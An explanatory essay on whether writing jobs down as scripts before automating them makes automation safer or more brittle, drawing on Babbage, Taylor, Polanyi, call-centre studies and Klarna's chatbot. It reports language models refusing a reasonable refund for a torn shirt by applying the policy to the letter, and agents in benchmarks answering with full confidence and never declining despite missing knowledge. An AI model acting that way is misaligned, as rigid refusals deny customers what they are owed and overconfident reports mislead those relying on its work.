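# Does scripting human work before automating it make the automation safer or more brittle?

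## What scripting a job means, and why it might help or harm automation

Scripting a job means writing out what a worker should say or do, and in what order, so that someone new to the work can do it by following the script. A script that an organisation adopts as its official instructions for a recurring task is called a standard operating procedure, or SOP. Call centres, health services and factories have scripted work, and some have later handed the scripted work to software. People disagree about whether a script helps with automation. Some argue that it does, because a machine needs explicit instructions and the script supplies them. Others argue that a machine built on the script will fail in unusual cases, because the script omits what experienced workers know about them.

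### One refund, handled three ways

*Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) uses a case that illustrates most of the problem. A shirt company accepts returns only if the shirt is in its original condition. A customer wants to return a shirt that arrived torn.

An experienced clerk would probably pay the refund. She knows that the rule exists to stop people from wearing a shirt and then sending it back, a reason the department never wrote down because everyone there already knew it. A new clerk works from a script. She has to check whether the shirt is in its original condition, and because it isn't, the next step is a polite refusal. If she feels uneasy, she can pass the case to someone with more knowledge or authority (escalation) or depart from the script on her own judgment (an override). Software built from the same script will also refuse, and it can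 escalate only if someone programmed it to.

The torn shirt is an exception, a case that the written procedure does not cover or handles wrongly. A system is brittle if it performs well on expected cases but fails badly on others, often without warning. The refund software could process ten thousand ordinary returns correctly and still be brittle.

DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues presented the case to American adults, and 72.7% said they would process the return. Thirteen language models from 2024 and 2025 mostly refused. The reasoning from OpenAI's o1 was that the shirt was not in its original condition and so failed the policy. Newer models have replaced most of these, so the refusal rates are weak evidence about current software, but the refusals are still examples of following a script to the letter.

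The company could get the experienced clerk's knowledge into a machine in several ways. Codification turns it into explicit rules, steps or documents. This usually takes knowledge elicitation, which means getting her to state what she knows so that someone can write it down or program it. The company could instead write a specification, a precise statement of what counts as doing the task correctly, such as "the customer never pays for damage that the company or its carrier caused". Or it could keep demonstrations, which are records of her doing the task, and train a machine on them.

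### The case for writing the job down

One of the oldest arguments for scripting comes from Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical calculators. In the early 1830s, he argued that dividing a job into steps lets an employer buy only the skill each step needs. In the pin trade, the man who tinned the pins earned six shillings a day, while the women who fixed the heads earned about one shilling and threepence. Paying the tinner's wage for every step would have made pins cost three and three-quarter times as much.

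Babbage's better example is a huge set of mathematical tables commissioned by the French revolutionary government. Gaspard de Prony ran the project and organised it like a pin factory. Five or six leading mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight people with solid mathematics turned the formulas into numbers and checked the results. Another sixty to eighty people only added and subtracted, because many tables can be extended by addition alone. For example, the gaps between successive square numbers grow by two each time, so 25 plus 11 gives 36, and 36 plus 13 gives 49. Nine-tenths of the adders knew no further arithmetic, and Babbage reported that they were usually more accurate than people who did. He expected a calculating engine to replace all the adders.

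This is a very clear case of scripting before automating, and the conditions were very favourable. Addition has no unexpected cases like a torn shirt. The mathematicians who understood the formulas stayed on the project, and two separate workshops made the same calculations, so a mistake in one showed up as a disagreement with the other.

Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer, wanted to do the same for every trade. In *Principles of Scientific Management*, Taylor (1911) complained that workmen had learned their methods by word of mouth and so used perhaps fifty or a hundred different ways of doing each element of a job. He wanted managers to collect this knowledge, reduce it to "rules, laws, and formulae", and give each man written instructions a day ahead. At the Bethlehem Steel Company, he set a daily task of 47 tons for pig-iron loaders, who had averaged 12½. Whether or not that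 target was reasonable, a script can help when fifty methods are in use, because most workers are not using the best one and a script can bring it to all of them.

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) developed an economic theory of the link between scripts and machines. They called a task "routine" if machines can accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules. They argued that computers still worked in essentially the same way as the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove whatever pattern someone had punched into its cards. On this account, a task must be codified before it can be automated, because programmers cannot write rules that nobody can state. Their examples of tasks that rules could not describe were driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque.

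*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) explains that earlier machines could only follow scripts that people devised, while modern AI can learn abilities inductively, without anyone spelling out the procedure. Automation therefore no longer strictly requires a script, but a script still has practical benefits. It makes treatment consistent, shortens training, and lets a manager read in advance what the machine is supposed to do.

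Scripting can also reduce the number of exceptions. Autor and colleagues cite a point by Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer, that controlling the environment is a substitute for flexibility. The shirt company could send every return through a web form with five permitted reasons, including "arrived damaged", which would make the torn shirt a routine case.

### What the page leaves out

The case against scripting starts from tacit knowledge, which a person uses in acting but cannot fully put into words. "There are things that we know but cannot tell," wrote the philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) in *Tacit Knowing*. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how, and may believe a wrong explanation. Polanyi thought this was because she attends to the ride and relies on many small muscular adjustments without attending to them. If she switches her attention to the adjustments,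 she rides worse. An interviewer who asks an expert for her steps is therefore asking about things she does not normally attend to.

Polanyi accepted that studying a skill movement by movement can identify some of its parts and help in training. But he held that such studies are always incomplete, because the learner still has to discover the knack of putting the parts together. Teaching succeeds only as far as pupils use their own intelligence to work out what the instruction leaves out. Economists took up this problem as "Polanyi's paradox", the name Autor (2014) gave it in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*.

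People fill in details that a script leaves out, which makes automation difficult. A sensible clerk who reads "original condition" takes it to mean "as the customer received it" without noticing that she has added anything. The script then appears to work, and its owners credit the script rather than the clerk. Conventional software can't fill in the missing detail. A language model will add something, since it has learned from a great deal of human writing, but not necessarily what this department would have added.

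Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, apply the argument to whole organisations. A procedure usually records what to do when things go as intended, but seldom records when the same action went wrong. Their example is a policy of showing empathy to upset customers before discussing a solution. The policy doesn't cover the customer who wanted a refund figure and grew angrier at repeated empathy. They draw on Julian Orr's study of copier technicians, who preserved such cases by telling each other stories about difficult repairs. Li and Zhao also think most escalation rules are too vague to use. If the rule is "Complex cases go to a human", a clerk or a machine has to guess what counts as complex, whereas an instruction to escalate when the customer's need is unclear specifies what the human has to settle.

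At least in offices, more of the missing knowledge can be written down than Polanyi's bicycle example suggests. The sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge: relational, which sits in people's everyday practice and dealings with one another; somatic, which is held in the body; and collective, which a group holds together. Lewis et al. (2026), who summarise his scheme in *Hivemind*, think AI systems that remember their users' work can begin to capture relational knowledge, but not the other two kinds.

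Much of what procedures omit looks relational. Nakayama, Sota and colleagues (2026), in *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents*, began with a 21-line procedure for approving expenses under $250, which left unclear whether exactly $250 counts. After a developer added what an AI agent needed, the procedure was 72 lines long, or about 446 with the supporting notes, which held much technical detail such as which system to query. The ratio is weak evidence of how much real procedures omit, because a language model wrote the original as a test case. Still, all the additions were things a person could write down.

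Even a small gap in an agent's knowledge can do damage, because nothing shows that the knowledge is missing. In the *Era by Eon* (2026) benchmark, twelve AI agents were asked two questions about company records that nobody had labelled as the right ones to use. To answer, an agent had to notice, for instance, that one project had stopped changing on a particular day. The agents succeeded once in 72 runs, and the four strongest never declined to answer. In *PRAXIS* (2026), a coding agent did not know about an unwritten agreement between software components. It finished its work with full confidence and failed every test.

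### Recording, filtering, and changing the workers

Arguments about scripts often run together three effects that need different remedies.

A script records knowledge. If the refund window, the spending limits and the fix for a payment error that only one clerk knew are written down, her employer still has them after she resigns. If the record is poor, the remedy is to write down more.

Scripting also filters out whatever does not fit into steps, and a reader of the finished script cannot tell that anything is missing. Perhaps the experienced clerk could sense from the wording of a letter that the customer was lying. A longer script will not capture that, but keeping her available to consult might, as might training a machine on her decisions. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues tested a form of such training called fine-tuning, in which an existing AI model is trained further on examples of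 a particular task. Before fine-tuning, the refusal rates of OpenAI's GPT-4o differed from people's by 42.6 percentage points on average. Training on people's yes-or-no answers cut the gap to 29.3 points, and training on just 50 answers with reasons cut it to 15.9. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, came slightly closer to people when it was trained on the answers without reasons.

The third effect is on the people who follow the script. A clerk may follow one for three years without learning why the original-condition rule exists. Deskilling is the loss of skill in a job or workforce when decisions move from workers to rules or machines, and scholars have long disagreed about how widespread it is. Taylor openly intended his rules to "replace the judgment of the individual workman". Sarah O'Connor, in The Straits Times' *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026), calls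 his collecting of knowledge a power grab and recalls the strikes that followed.

Loss of skill also does not follow automatically when machines take over part of a job. Autor and Thompson compare two groups of American clerks over roughly four decades. Software took over accounting clerks' filing and basic arithmetic and left them the difficult reconciliations. Their wages rose 39% while their numbers fell 32%. Inventory clerks lost the tracking and pricing calculations and kept the counting and stocking, and their wages fell 13% while their numbers grew 175%. Wages are only a rough guide to who can handle an unusual case, but the comparison is a reason to ask which part of the job the script takes over.

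A script can also be incomplete because workers withhold what they know. In *The Principles of Scientific Management*, Taylor predicted that a workman who discovered a better rule would almost inevitably keep it secret. A worker who expects the script to replace her has the same motive, and exceptions are the easiest thing to leave out.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an office handles 1,000 refund requests, of which 950 are routine and 50 are exceptions. An expert gets 94% of the routine cases right, since she is sometimes tired or inconsistent, and 80% of the exceptions. The script gets 98% of the routine cases right and 20% of the exceptions. In the last two rows of the table, the script's user can pass exceptions to the expert, who handles them with her usual accuracy.

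| Who decides | Routine errors | Errors on exceptions | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 57 | 10 | 67 |
| Script alone | 19 | 40 | 59 |
| Script, with half the exceptions escalated | 19 | 25 | 44 |
| Script, with every exception escalated | 19 | 10 | 29 |

A manager who tracks only overall accuracy will prefer the script alone (94.1%) to the expert alone (93.3%), but the script makes four times as many errors on exceptions. Suppose a routine error does 1 unit of harm and an error on an exception does *c* units. The expert's errors then do 57 + 10*c* units of harm, and the script's do 19 + 40*c*. The script is the worse choice when 30*c* exceeds 38, which happens once an error on an exception does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a routine error. Wrongly refusing the owner of a torn shirt could easily do that much harm.

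The threshold depends on how common exceptions are. If they make up 1% of cases instead of 5%, an error on an exception must be 6.6 times as harmful as a routine error before the script does more harm than good. At 10%, the script does more harm than good even if an error on an exception is only two-thirds as harmful as a routine one. An office that has never counted its exceptions cannot know whether a script would help.

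Escalating exceptions to an expert works better than relying on either the expert or the script alone, provided that someone can recognise an exception when they see it and the expert is still employed. A clerk trained on the script may not have learned to recognise exceptions.

### Two meanings of "safer"

People who call scripted automation safer may mean that it is predictable and easy to inspect. The same request gets the same answer, an auditor can read the rule before anyone applies it, and one correction fixes every later case. Or they may mean that it handles unusual cases correctly. In the worked example, the script alone is more predictable and easier to inspect, but much worse at handling unusual cases.

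Neither meaning is best in every case. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues also asked people about a family whose income was one dollar above the limit for a welfare benefit, and 79.1% approved the benefit. Many readers will find that humane, but an agency legally bound by the limit might have to count the benefit as an unlawful payment. The researchers accept that rigid rule-following may be preferable where exceptions carry serious legal consequences or affect many other people.

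Predictability matters in unusual cases because a script makes the same mistake every time. It refuses every torn shirt, for example, whereas an expert's errors are scattered and hard to trace to a cause. If the company reads its complaints, it can find the fault quickly and fix it by adding one line to the script. But if it checks only whether clerks and software followed the procedure, every refusal will pass the check.

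## Call centres: what scripts did to agents' knowledge

Call centres spread quickly through Britain in the 1990s, and some replaced offices where clerks had handled the same enquiries without a script. Sociologists disagree about whether the change destroyed what the clerks knew, partly because they don't distinguish between three outcomes. Knowledge left out of the scripts can disappear when the people who have it leave, it can move to other staff, or agents can keep using it where their managers don't see it.

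### How a script runs a call

*From commitment to control*, Ellis's 2007 doctoral thesis, describes roughly how a scripted call went at British Gas, the former state gas monopoly. The phone system put the next caller through as soon as an agent was free. She opened the customer's account, found out what the call was about, and typed in the answers to a set of questions on her screen. The software then offered a short list of responses that company procedure allowed. If a fitter had replaced the customer's meter, for example, she chose "Exchange Meter" from a menu, and notes on the screen explained what to enter in each box. The software flagged any figure outside the expected range, and she had to tick a box to override the warning. She also typed a note on the account for the next agent to take a call from that customer.

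The company had to answer 90% of calls within thirty seconds. It allowed agents one minute of paperwork per call and limited their breaks to 4% of working time. Agents typed a code whenever they were unavailable, so supervisors could tell to the second what each was doing. Supervisors also scored a sample of calls on more than thirty points, including tone of voice and whether the agent had completed the right tasks. An agent whose average fell below 90% risked disciplinary action.

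Some centres gave agents more freedom. At the two centres Lloyd and Payne visited for *What is a skilled job?* (2008), managers encouraged agents to go off the script and chat, provided they included the required messages, such as repeating the customer's name a set number of times.

Agents' options when a call didn't fit the script depended on the employer. The agents Lloyd and Payne met passed anything outside their narrow job to someone else. *Transforming Knowledge and Skills* (Jewson, Felstead and colleagues, 2007) reports that operators at a county council in the Midlands had to find the answer themselves and ring back within a set time. At British Gas, agents could take the problem to a supervisor, but by the late 1990s this often didn't help much.

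### Braverman's deskilling thesis

In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), the American Marxist Harry Braverman argued that capitalist employers tend to strip skill out of jobs. An employer buys a worker's time but not a fixed amount of work, and a worker who alone knows how to do the job largely controls its pace. This gives managers a reason to collect the workers' knowledge, keep the planning for themselves and give the workers instructions to carry out. Braverman called this the separation of conception and execution, and he thought Frederick Winslow Taylor had stated the method openly. Splitting up the work also saves on wages, as Babbage described.

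If Braverman's argument holds for call centres, agents should need less knowledge and training than the clerks before them, and should be paid less. Their managers should now have the knowledge that agents no longer have.

The British sociologist Phil Taylor and Bain (1999) applied the argument to call centres in *'An assembly line in the head'*. *Language management and language work in a multilingual call center* (Woydack, 2019) summarises their position that employers combine digital technology, monitoring and scripts to limit agents' autonomy, and set continuous targets like those of a production line. In their view, this is cheap and deskills the agents. Woodcock (2015) later developed the assembly-line image in an ethnography, a study in which the researcher spends a long time inside the workplace.

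No single conclusion is likely to fit every call centre. In *Work organization, control and the experience of work in call centres*, Taylor, Mulvey and colleagues compared nine streams of work at two centres and rejected the view that all call centres organise work alike. The evidence is also limited because Ellis, Lloyd and Payne, Jewson and colleagues and Woydack all relied mainly on interviews, observation or both, and none tested agents' skill directly or checked whether customers got the right answer.

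### British Gas: the experts left before the scripts arrived

Ellis comes closest to comparing the same people before and after scripting. He had worked at British Gas's Granton House office in Edinburgh, and in 2002 and 2003 he interviewed forty of its clerical workers. All had joined the company before 1986, so they had done both the old clerical work and the new call-centre work. The interviews typically took five or six hours each, and he compared them with company and union documents.

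Under the old system, clerks specialised in meter readings, debts, payments, or records and billing. A school-leaver began by sorting post and moved on to customers' accounts only when experienced colleagues judged her responsible enough. The company had reason to value expertise because, until the early 1980s, no computer checked what a clerk asked for, and mistakes were expensive. A metering clerk, for instance, divided a district into daily rounds for the meter readers and had to agree with the metering manager how many visits were realistic for its size and density. Teams looked after their own areas and could see an enquiry through to the end, so their mistakes were likely to come back to them. In records and billing, supervisors had come up through the team and helped with hard cases.

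Between 1993 and 1995, British Gas paid many of its older and most experienced staff to leave. In 1995 it brought in billing software that took clerks through each task step by step, and began moving the remaining clerks into a call centre. Service then collapsed. From late 1995 to the spring of 1996, 150 to 250 callers were commonly queuing. Ellis blames calls transferred from Newcastle, technical trouble with the billing software and the inexperience of many agents.

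The company had already lost much of its knowledge through the redundancies when call scripts arrived in 1999, so the scripts can't have caused the collapse. One long-serving worker thought the on-screen help was necessary only because the company now had "so many people who don't know what they are doing". On that view the scripts were a repair, and anyone who compares the expert clerks of 1990 with the scripted agents of 2000 will blame the scripts for a loss that the redundancies caused.

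The scripts reduced what the company asked of new agents. It cut their training from four weeks to three and paid them over £1,000 a year less than existing staff. Both changes fit Braverman's thesis. They are also the closest thing to a measure of skill in the British Gas evidence, but they reflect what managers thought agents needed and don't show how well new agents coped with unusual accounts.

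Braverman also expected managers to take over the knowledge, but this fits call centres less well. Supervisors no longer had to know the agents' work, and one agent said that supervisors couldn't really help with problems. To speak to one, she had to make an appointment and get time off the phones. This may have mattered more for exceptions than the wording of any script, because agents often had nobody nearby who could answer hard questions.

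Some of the old knowledge survived out of sight. Experienced agents kept "pending" files on complicated enquiries, worked on them through meal breaks and used their personal contacts in other offices. Managers saw these habits as old-fashioned and wasteful. A new recruit with three weeks' training could hardly have copied them, because she wouldn't have known whom to ring.

This account warrants caution. The people Ellis interviewed had lived through an unwelcome change, and some were recalling their first jobs nearly thirty years later. One remembered the clerical work as easy, and Ellis calls it routine. Phil Taylor supervised Ellis's doctoral thesis, so it isn't an independent check on Taylor and Bain.

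### How agents rated their own skill

Lloyd and Payne asked whether routine call-centre work takes much skill. From eight call centres in a larger project, they chose the two with the simplest jobs and held 44 interviews with managers, team leaders and agents. At one centre, many agents booked appointments for people who wanted a new heating system. Agents at the other handled only one type of savings account. Initial training lasted three to five days at the heating centre and two weeks at the savings centre. Managers and workers thought new agents took a couple of months at most to become fully competent.

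Lloyd and Payne asked 23 workers whether the job was skilled. Thirteen said no, five said yes, and five said it required certain skills but was not a skilled job. Those who said no thought nearly anyone could talk, listen and stay polite. One man who said yes pointed out that the next caller might be old, angry or deaf, and that each needed different handling. He also admitted that he spent most of the day on autopilot, looking out of the window.

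These answers are good evidence that a scripted job feels unskilled to most of the people in it, but weaker evidence of what agents knew. If Polanyi was right, people can't fully report the knowledge they act on, and Lloyd and Payne note that agents may have taken their social skills for granted. Lloyd and Payne also didn't compare the agents with anyone who had done the same work before scripting, so the interviews can't establish that anyone lost a skill.

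Callaghan and Thompson (2002), in *We recruit attitude*, took a more generous view. They studied an employer whose selection process for routine call-centre work was far more rigorous than the two-hour one Lloyd and Payne found, and they also looked at how it trained recruits. They regarded agents as skilled managers of emotion who had their own ideas about how to treat callers and might, for example, take time to chat with a lonely one. Yet one agent they quote said, "I don't think there is a skill involved, you can train a monkey."

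Lloyd and Payne answer that so many people have these abilities that employers needn't pay extra for them. The two centres they studied could replace 20 to 30% of their workforce each year with little apparent difficulty. Their argument about wages is sound, since wages depend partly on scarcity, but it doesn't settle how much a script leaves out. They borrow the phrase "ubiquitous expertise" from Harry Collins, who used it for the huge body of tacit knowledge behind ordinary social life. An employer can safely leave that knowledge out of a script as long as the script is read by a person who already has it.

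### Knowledge that moved to other staff

At the council that Jewson and colleagues studied, much of the knowledge passed to different people. The council replaced its switchboard with a call centre in 2001. By 2006, 34 full-time-equivalent staff were answering over 4,000 calls a week and dealing with about 190 of the council's 360 main types of enquiry. The researchers interviewed politicians, managers and operators, spent about two weeks watching the work, and collected survey forms on 8,874 calls.

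Specialist departments used to do this work, and their local offices often did it differently. A change team agreed a common procedure with each department, then turned it into electronic forms and call guides that a non-specialist could follow. A third of the calls in the survey were for library renewals, which needed little judgement. But operators also took reports of broken traffic lights and potholes. Callers often didn't know which details mattered, so the operator had to draw them out and decide how urgent the fault was.

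Social-care calls at night were a harder test. Social workers used to answer these calls themselves, and when they were out on emergencies, callers reached an answering machine. Under the new arrangement, an operator always answered and phoned a social worker at home if the case needed an immediate response. This saved the council money, but the operator now made the first judgement about which cases were urgent. Jewson and colleagues did not measure how often operators got it right.

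The operators also learned things that the separate departments could not easily learn. They could compare how departments worked and guide callers through the council's confusing structure. They might tell an applicant that the support of a key official mattered more than the formal rules. They also took calls for which there was "no script", including questions about dead swans, mortgage advice and Viking helmets.

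The council's route for escalating questions to specialists was less reliable and depended heavily on personal goodwill. Some departmental staff had feared for their jobs, and some were hard to reach or passed operators around. Departments also sometimes failed to report staff changes, so operators might ring the wrong person. Operators learned who was cooperative and went to them, and came to regard an answer as a favour. At times they gave advice they thought should have come from a specialist, because they didn't want to send the caller away with nothing.

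Complaints were a better way to find failures. People whose streetlight stayed broken rang the same number again, and the operator could send the department a complaint form that required a rapid response. But some specialists now dealt with the public only when something had gone wrong, so they missed the routine calls from which they might have learned how their services were working.

### Knowledge that senior managers didn't see

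Woydack and Rampton (2016) object in *Text trajectories in a multilingual call centre* that critics who call scripts deskilling have rarely looked closely at how people produce and use them. They followed a calling script from its production to its use on the phone and found that agents adapted it a good deal, individually and together.

Woydack describes how this happened at a London centre that rang businesses for outside clients, often with marketing calls. She worked there for four years, on the phones and as a trainer, and interviewed more than seventy staff. The client supplied a master script with eight parts, from getting past whoever answered the phone to confirming the contact's details and ending the call. Agents whom managers considered native speakers translated it. Team leaders read it aloud to new agents and stressed the points that every call had to cover.

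Agents then rewrote the pitch in their own words, usually by hand. They copied colleagues who got better results and added notes after their first few calls. A German agent warned that greeting strangers by their first names, as the British did, wouldn't work in Germany, where callers had to be formal and use the correct title. Another agent compared the script to the training wheels on a bicycle and said that "you need to know when to let it go".

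Some agents learned language skills from the script. A woman whose German was shaky used it to improve her grammar, and a man who had joined with limited English described the job as a language course that paid him. A former team leader had seen people who "barely spoke any English" do very well. On the more demanding campaigns, which the centre reserved for experienced agents, a call could last twenty minutes and consist largely of questions about the other person's problems.

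This is strong evidence that some people can learn while working from a script, but weaker evidence about exceptions. On the simpler campaigns, success meant that someone agreed to receive a report and a follow-up call, so an agent who improvised badly usually lost only a sales lead. Woydack relied on what she saw and what agents told her, and gave no language tests before and after. The agents also had no earlier, unscripted version of the job to compare it with.

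Senior managers saw very little of this skill. They wanted agents to read the script word for word, and judged them by the software's figures for calls and leads. Floor managers knew about the rewriting and encouraged it because they believed it brought in more leads. They also kept the rewriting out of the software, since a record would have revealed that they were ignoring instructions. Braverman expected knowledge to collect at the top, but here the agents and floor managers had it.

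Hidden knowledge is easily lost when agents leave. At one centre with about sixty seats, around twenty new agents started each week, and those who left presumably took much of what they had learned with them.

### What targets kept out of the record

Time targets affected what companies could later learn about the work. A senior agent at British Gas remembered a thorough colleague who took perhaps seventy calls a day when the target was a hundred. Ignoring breaks, that colleague spent nearly six and a half minutes on each call in a seven-and-a-half-hour shift, while the target allowed four and a half. The extra two minutes may have gone to customers who needed them, but the statistics showed only a shortfall of thirty calls.

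When queues threatened the thirty-second target, British Gas told agents to pose as switchboard operators, take a message and promise that someone would ring back. Ellis reports that the company handed out these messages when the phones were quieter. One agent told him that nobody ever dealt with them and that the customers rang again, angrier. Either way, the queue figures improved before anyone had solved the customer's problem.

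Agents also altered the record to help customers. If an enquiry was taking too long, some switched the code on their phones and quickly switched it back, which restarted the clock and kept the alarm from going off. Ellis found that they mostly wanted time to finish the enquiry properly. Bain and Taylor (2000), in *Entrapped by the ‘electronic panopticon’?*, used similar evidence of resistance at a telecommunications call centre to reject the claim that electronic monitoring had made supervisors' power perfect.

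The council's records also had gaps, even though it set no limit on the length of calls. Its operators skipped or worked round questions on a form that a caller might find irrelevant or intrusive, and suggested suitable answers to other questions. The department received a form that looked complete and could not tell how the operator had filled it in.

Anyone who later automated these jobs from the scripts, forms and call statistics would have missed most of what experienced agents did with an awkward case. British Gas began recording calls in 1999, but recordings would have preserved only the conversations with customers, not the pending file or the call to a contact in another office.

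## Call centres: what happened when software joined or replaced the agents

Customer service text chats leave a fuller record than the phone calls at British Gas did, because the software keeps every message. Developers can train a model on that record without first writing a script. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied a company that gave its agents an assistant trained on such a record. Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia used software to take over agents' work, and both later partly reversed their decisions.

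### An assistant trained on good agents' chats

The agents answered technical questions from small-business owners in the United States, mostly from offices in the Philippines. A chat lasted about 40 minutes, and agents spent much of that time finding out what was wrong. The best agents often asked more questions before settling on a diagnosis, which took longer at first but kept them from solving the wrong problem. Managers seldom taught this, and many just told agents that their chats were too long.

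The assistant's developers fine-tuned one of OpenAI's GPT language models on past chats. They labelled the chats with results, such as whether the agent had solved the problem and how long the chat took, and marked the chats handled by agents the company considered top performers. They trained the model further to favour replies that showed empathy and pointed to the right technical document.

During a chat, the assistant offered the agent suggested replies and links to company documents, based on the conversation so far. Suppose a customer couldn't track employees' hours on business trips. If he had mentioned that he used the premium version, the agent had to find the fault, but a customer with the standard version needed to upgrade because it didn't include the feature. Agents could send, edit or ignore the suggestions, and on average they followed 38% of them. The assistant offered nothing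 in situations for which the developers had too little training data.

The company introduced the assistant gradually, mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. It had a limited budget for licences, and only two people ran the three-hour training sessions, so members of the same team started at different times. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared how each agent's results changed after she got the assistant with how results changed over the same months among agents who didn't have it yet. This accounts for lasting differences between agents and for busy periods such as tax season. Managers chose who went first, which could have biased the results, but the gains were similar in a small pilot whose users were chosen at random.

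### Gains for new agents but not for the best

Across 5,172 agents and three million chats, the assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15%, from a starting rate of about two. Most of the gain came from shorter chats and from handling several at once. The share of problems solved and customer satisfaction hardly changed.

With the assistant, the least skilled fifth of agents solved 36% more problems per hour. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled fifth solved no more problems per hour than before, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant's advice distracted these agents or gave them an easier option than working out a better reply. They still followed more of its advice over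 time, which could harm later versions of the assistant because their chats are also used to train it.

The gains among new agents are good evidence that the chats contained useful knowledge that these agents had not learned from the company's training and documents. They don't show that learning from chats works better than a good script, because no group of agents received an improved script for comparison. The assistant also took its links from written documents. And because the developers labelled chats by length as well as by result, the software's training may have given too little weight to slow, thorough agents like the one at British Gas who took seventy calls a day.

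### Rare problems and outages

Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted the chats by topic to see whether the assistant helped with unusual work. Half the chats were about payroll and tax or account access, and the assistant shortened these by about 10%. It shortened chats on moderately rare topics the most, by 14%, and the rarest tenth of chats by 11%. It probably helped less with common problems because agents already knew how to handle them, and less with the rarest because it had few examples of them.

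A rare topic is not necessarily an exception, though. Few customers ask how to deduct child support from an employee's wages, but a document could cover it completely. A routine password reset could turn out to involve a stolen account. The researchers also measured only how long these chats lasted, so a quick wrong answer would have counted as an improvement.

Researchers used outages, when the assistant failed for minutes or hours, to check whether agents had learned anything or simply depended on the software. During outages, agents who had used it for only a month worked at roughly their old speed, but after three months of use they were faster than before they had it. The improvement appeared among agents who had followed its suggestions closely from the start, not among those who had mostly ignored them. The estimates are noisy, outages may have coincided with unusual chats, and the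 measure was again speed.

A field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, supports the same conclusion. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that agents with an AI assistant replied faster and took a larger part in the conversation, even later in the chat, when the assistant no longer operated. The experiment found little evidence that they passively relied on its text.

At the American company, customers' requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter, from about 6% of chats. Either better answers or more polished wording would explain the drop, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on how many cases agents actually escalated. If wording was the reason, managers may have heard about fewer of the agents' mistakes.

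### Klarna: a chatbot that works from the manuals

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, launched a customer-service chatbot with OpenAI in February 2024. In its first month, according to OpenAI, the chatbot held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's total, and did the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents, and repeat inquiries fell by 25%. Until then, Klarna had paid outside firms for about 3,000 agents.

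This chatbot relied much more on written instructions than the assistant Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, Siemiatkowski compared the software to an employee who arrives each morning having forgotten everything about Klarna. The manuals therefore had to be detailed enough for a random person to look up the right answer, even if slowly. Some of the old ones weren't, and he said improving them helped the human agents too.

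Preparing for automation exposed gaps that experienced agents had presumably been filling, which supports writing the job down first. This account comes from a chief executive promoting his own product, but an outside test is consistent with his description of how the chatbot worked. A software engineer tried it for The Pragmatic Engineer's *Klarna's AI chatbot* (2024). It repeated or summarised passages from Klarna's documents, added the price, shop and date of his order, and passed anything more complicated to a person. In fifteen minutes of trying, he couldn't get it to invent anything.

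This kind of escalation protects customers whose problems look unusual, but it is less help to those whose problems only seem ordinary, like the owner of the torn shirt.

Klarna has said little about which conversations went wrong. Siemiatkowski told Sequoia Capital that the chatbot did not resolve many complex queries well, but he didn't describe them. About 30% of customers didn't use it, most commonly because they typed "Agent" straight away. He thought many of them were put off by bad experiences with older chatbots, so a transfer to a person doesn't prove that the software failed.

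In an early Klarna trial, a bug meant that a few thousand customers couldn't tell they were talking to AI. Staff checked the AI's answers by reading the transcripts and concluded that it was doing very well. Reading transcripts is a better way to find mistakes than asking customers for a score, but Klarna was judging its own work.

### What Klarna reversed

In May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). Klarna had paused hiring for more than a year. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes Klarna's new plan to test agents who would log in from home when they wanted work, and eventually to replace the few thousand agents it still outsourced.

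Klarna kept the chatbot, and a spokesperson told CX Dive that it still handled two-thirds of inquiries, the same share as in its first month. Global Payroll Association's *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025) reports that by November, Siemiatkowski was saying the chatbot did the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million.

Klarna has since continued both to recruit agents and to automate. In an interview covered by Mitchell (2026) in *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps*, Siemiatkowski described a two-tier service, with AI for basic requests and people for "VIP" service. Klarna was recruiting enthusiastic customers to work part-time as agents, and he said satisfaction scores were "through the roof". He also expected the company's total staff to fall from over 3,000 to below 2,000 by 2030. In November 2026, International Business Times UK's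 *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) still used Klarna to illustrate an "AI boomerang". The same month, Klarna gave a small group of users another AI assistant, for shopping, bookings and returns, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group*. Klarna hired more people for the conversations its chatbot didn't handle and kept automating the rest, so "boomerang" is a misleading description.

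It is hard to say how much missing knowledge of exceptions contributed. "Lower quality" could mean that the chatbot mishandled unusual cases, but it could equally mean that customers waited too long for a person or disliked talking to software. Siemiatkowski also said that, for the sake of the brand, customers should know they could always reach a human. Publicity may also have mattered, since Klarna was about to sell shares in New York and had reason to reassure customers. Klarna's recruitment of people who already knew the product well is weak evidence that missing knowledge was part of the problem.

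The satisfaction scores from the launch can't settle it either. Suppose 5% of conversations are exceptions, and satisfaction with those falls by 20 points while the rest stay the same. The overall score would fall by one point, which a company could easily overlook.

In Klarna's accounts, spending on customer service and operations fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023, as Fintech Takes points out. The chatbot launched in 2024, when spending fell again to $203 million. If service got worse because Klarna was cutting costs, some of the decline in service may predate the chatbot.

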